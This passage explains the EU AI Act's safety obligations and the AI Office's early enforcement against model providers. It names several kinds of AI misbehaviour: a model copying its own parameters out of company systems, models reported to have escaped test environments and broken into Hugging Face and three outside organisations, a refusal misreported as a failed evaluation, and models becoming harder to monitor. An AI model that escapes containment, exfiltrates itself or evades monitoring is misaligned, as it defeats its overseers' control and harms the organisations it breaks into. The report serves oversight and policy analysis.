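The company now trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and limits the riskiest biological functions to vetted users. These safeguards have to withstand people who try to get around them, so the company repeats the study with participants who are good at tricking models. This time the model raises their success rate by only 6 points, or 11 with the margin. The company judges this risk acceptable and can proceed if the other risks are acceptable too.

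The company also has to prevent theft of the model. The chapter requires protection against at least insiders and non-state attackers, whom it describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. The company must protect against other attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, only if it expects them. The security commitment doesn't cover models less capable than one the public can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing them.

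### The model report

The company must send the Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report has to explain:

- how the company developed the model and how it expects people to use it
- why the remaining risks are acceptable, and what would make that judgment invalid
- how each relevant evaluation worked and what it found, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs
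- what the outside evaluators reported, or why there were none
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples help the Office check a company's reported results. For example, a company might report that its model failed a set of virology tasks when the model had refused to attempt them, and a few transcripts could reveal this. The Office can ask for more samples. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

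If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June in the example. It must still send an interim version explaining why it went ahead. After that, it must update the report when something undermines its reasoning. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

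After release, the company must also monitor how people use the model and give outside researchers free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. At the fourth Taskforce meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information from real-world use could support risk assessments and supplement the tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

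### Serious incidents

The time limit for reporting a serious incident starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly led to the harm is enough to start it.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
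| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose the company learns on 6 September 2027 that an attacker used its model to steal a hospital's patient records. By 11 September, it must report what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and how the company is responding. It must then send an update at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, its final report, including an analysis of the causes, is due by 31 December. Under the chapter, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

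### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires providers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their managers and boards. DG CNECT published a detailed interpretation on 28 October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It includes a checklist for allocating four responsibilities, which the chapter itself illustrates with typical roles:

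| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance that the system works | The head of internal audit |

In the example, the head of research would be responsible for managing the biological risk. A different executive would check whether a 5-point margin was enough, because the head of research has a strong interest in releasing on 1 June.

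Many companies had little of this in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the published frameworks of twelve companies. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. The DG CNECT report concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities because, in its assessment, this area most needs clarification.

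### Do companies mark their own work?

Providers choose their own risk tiers and safety margins, run many of the tests themselves and decide whether the result is acceptable. Critics compare this to students grading their own homework. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the Code by pointing to the outside evaluations. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, also welcomed much of the Code but wanted more detail on those evaluations and more guidance on identifying risks.

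The Office's access to the documents is probably the better defence. It can compare several companies' unredacted frameworks, notice that one has set its boundary for biological risk far higher than the others, and ask why. It can also demand records of that company's key decisions. Outsiders see only summaries, which companies have to publish only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

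But the chapter does not require the Office's approval before a release. The company in the example could send its Model Report on the morning of 1 June and release the model that afternoon. Unless the Office had objected to the framework in the spring, its review would begin after the public had the model. The review can still lead to corrections, but it may come too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

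The weaknesses of companies' existing frameworks suggest that the Office has much to object to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall is avoidable.

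These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. Some of the twelve have not signed it, the criteria are not the Code's, and the versions that companies send to the Office may be more detailed than the public ones. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring compliance by comparing company documents with the Code's third draft. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Both results can be true, because a company can mention a practice without committing to it in terms that anyone could check.

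Nobody appears to have published a score of the signatories' frameworks against the Code's final text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks are also limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared signatories with other developers on transparency across 39 models. The signatories scored only marginally higher, at 27.6 against 26.3. However, the comparison covered public information, while the safety chapter mostly requires companies to inform the Office.

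A company could also satisfy the chapter on paper without making its models safe enough. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published a template framework based mainly on the chapter, with example wording and blanks for companies to fill in. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

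## How has the AI Office used its powers over the most capable models?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel providers to explain how they control their models' risks, and to fine them if they break the rules. By 6 December, it was known to have used only its mildest power, requesting information. It had not announced any model evaluations, orders to providers or fines.

### From questions to fines

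Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any further information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

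If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office doesn't have to show that earlier answers were insufficient to begin this kind of evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require the provider to give them access to the model, including its source code.

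Under Article 93, as Christoph explains, the Commission can require a provider to fulfil its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, in which a company changes its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

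Fines come under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. The maximum is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30 per cent of turnover.

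The 7 per cent ceiling on fines that some reports mention applies to AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, not to the duties of model providers, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows. For model providers, Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for breaking the rules, answering requests for information badly, refusing access and ignoring a required measure. It does not contain the lower ceiling that Christoph gives for providers that withhold information or access, which is 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million.

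To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission can demand, and how providers can defend themselves

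The Act left the details to an implementing regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The rules on access are surprisingly strong. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model. It can also demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, which matters because the safeguards on a model's public version can hide what it can do. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did, which should help keep the Office's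 tests private.

Outside experts must be independent of all providers, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel, and the provider can object to an expert in writing. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned by working for the companies that build them, so a strict reading of the independence rule would shrink an already small pool. But a recent contract may not disqualify an expert, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take it into account.

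In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence must point to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding). The measures can include keeping a model off the market. Providers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, so this is the closest thing the Commission has to a veto, though it would have to learn of the danger in time to use it.

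A provider facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and answer them. It gets at least 21 days and 50 pages for its answer, not counting annexes. It can also see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the provider. Neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal documents.

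The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period. If a provider commits a single infringement on 1 March 2027 and receives a request for information about it on 1 March 2029, the Commission has until 1 March 2034 to impose a fine. Further steps could extend the deadline to 1 March 2037 at the latest, not counting any time the case spends in court. Models become obsolete much faster than that, so a late fine would punish the company without making the model any safer.

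### The first requests

The European Commission announced that the Office opened three channels for tip-offs when enforcement began. People who work with providers of AI systems or models can use a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report its provider through a separate channel. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it covers AI systems supervised by the Office, so members of the public have no obvious way to report concerns about a model itself.

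The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request without being fined, but the AI Act makes no such distinction, and Article 91 obliges the provider to reply.

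*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties. These providers were probably a minority, since the Code's drafters had expected the safety chapter to apply to few companies.

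In October, Virkkunen gave more detail on the safety questions, which covered security, evaluation by outsiders and how providers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On security, the Office wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Not every provider received a request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Even so, the Office chose a broad first round. In May, Christoph had described two ways to begin: ask all the Code's signatories how they were keeping their commitments, or wait for something to go wrong. The broad approach lets the Office compare answers, though in this case something had already gone wrong.

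### The models that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised by Constantin, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after its special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission said the requests required the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

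A further round became public in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news service Rapporteur that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the two incidents. If a company can no longer tell what its model is doing during a test, its assurance that nothing else has escaped is less reliable.

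On 25 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both. The second set of answers had arrived the day before. Regnier would not say how many incidents the companies had reported, according to the Taiwanese news article *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). It is unclear whether the first request was the general one from August or a separate one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the breaches to October.

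Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found either company in breach of the Act. The Office might have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but it would have had to consult the AI Board first. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November does not mention such a consultation.

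### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. On this reading, a company whose unreleased model breaks into someone else's computers may have violated other laws, such as those on computer crime, but not the AI Act.

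An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act against testing as such, but could act once a model had escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. The official considered that condition met because Hugging Face serves customers in the EU.

A weakness of this argument is that the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a break-in does not obviously do that. An escaped model may do damage in the EU without being offered to anyone there. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberately trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

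The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, whose duty to assess systemic risks includes those that stem from a model's development. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add little. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model can also fall due before training is finished, so the legislators evidently meant some duties to begin before release. Bloomberg's sources took a similar view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

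Both sides can probably be partly right. The exemption may protect the test itself, while the provider remains responsible for having assessed the risk that a test would go wrong. But a company with no model on the EU market is hard to describe as a provider with such a duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because they sell models in the EU, but the duty still has to attach to a particular model.

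If the model in the test was already on sale, the company's position is much weaker, because the exemption ends with release and all the Article 55 duties apply. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as part of the same model, which weakens the argument that the company was testing an unreleased version. The company would have a stronger case if the escaped model came from an entirely new training run. The Commission would then have to show either that Article 55 applies to a model before its release or that the company's internal use of the model already counted as placing it on the market.

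Another problem is that both companies disclosed their incidents before the Commission could impose fines. Their lawyers would presumably object to a fine for conduct that could not be fined when it happened. A risk assessment that stayed inadequate after 2 August would be a safer basis for a case, which may be one reason the Office asked what the companies had changed.

### How hard should the Office push?

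Commissioner Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are sufficient. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow them, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of their cases, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI did so under the AI Act. Benifei's account and these reports could both be true if the blog post came first, or if the officials did not share the notification. His complaint would be more serious in the first case, because incident reporting is meant to inform the supervisor early.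 OpenAI's notification is also slightly at odds with the view that the Act does not apply, although a cautious company might report an incident without conceding that it had to.

SaferAI and others have called on the Commission to use its new powers early. (SaferAI belongs to the consortium for CBRN risks, so it has an interest in the Office's testing work.) The Commission has argued for "constructive dialogue" with providers instead. This approach has some merit, because the Act's requirements are vague and no court has interpreted them. A company that expects a fine will have its lawyers write every answer, and an office with few specialists can learn more from engineers who are willing to talk.

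But the Office judged that dialogue over the summer's incidents had not produced enough information, so it had to send formal requests. Dialogue is probably more useful when the company knows what will follow if the talks fail. Christoph makes a similar point about binding commitments, arguing that if the first talks end in vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

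The Office has not been unusually slow so far. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms' duties under that law began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Office opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it would be moving about as quickly, with fewer staff and less experience. Even that pace may be too slow for AI, since a company may have replaced the model in question before the Commission reaches a decision.

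In November, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

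The demand for verification is harder to meet, because more requests for information would only produce more declarations. The implementing regulation already legally allows the Commission to check those declarations, including by accessing a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. To use that access, the Office needs people who can run the tests and a case in which it is prepared to insist on them.
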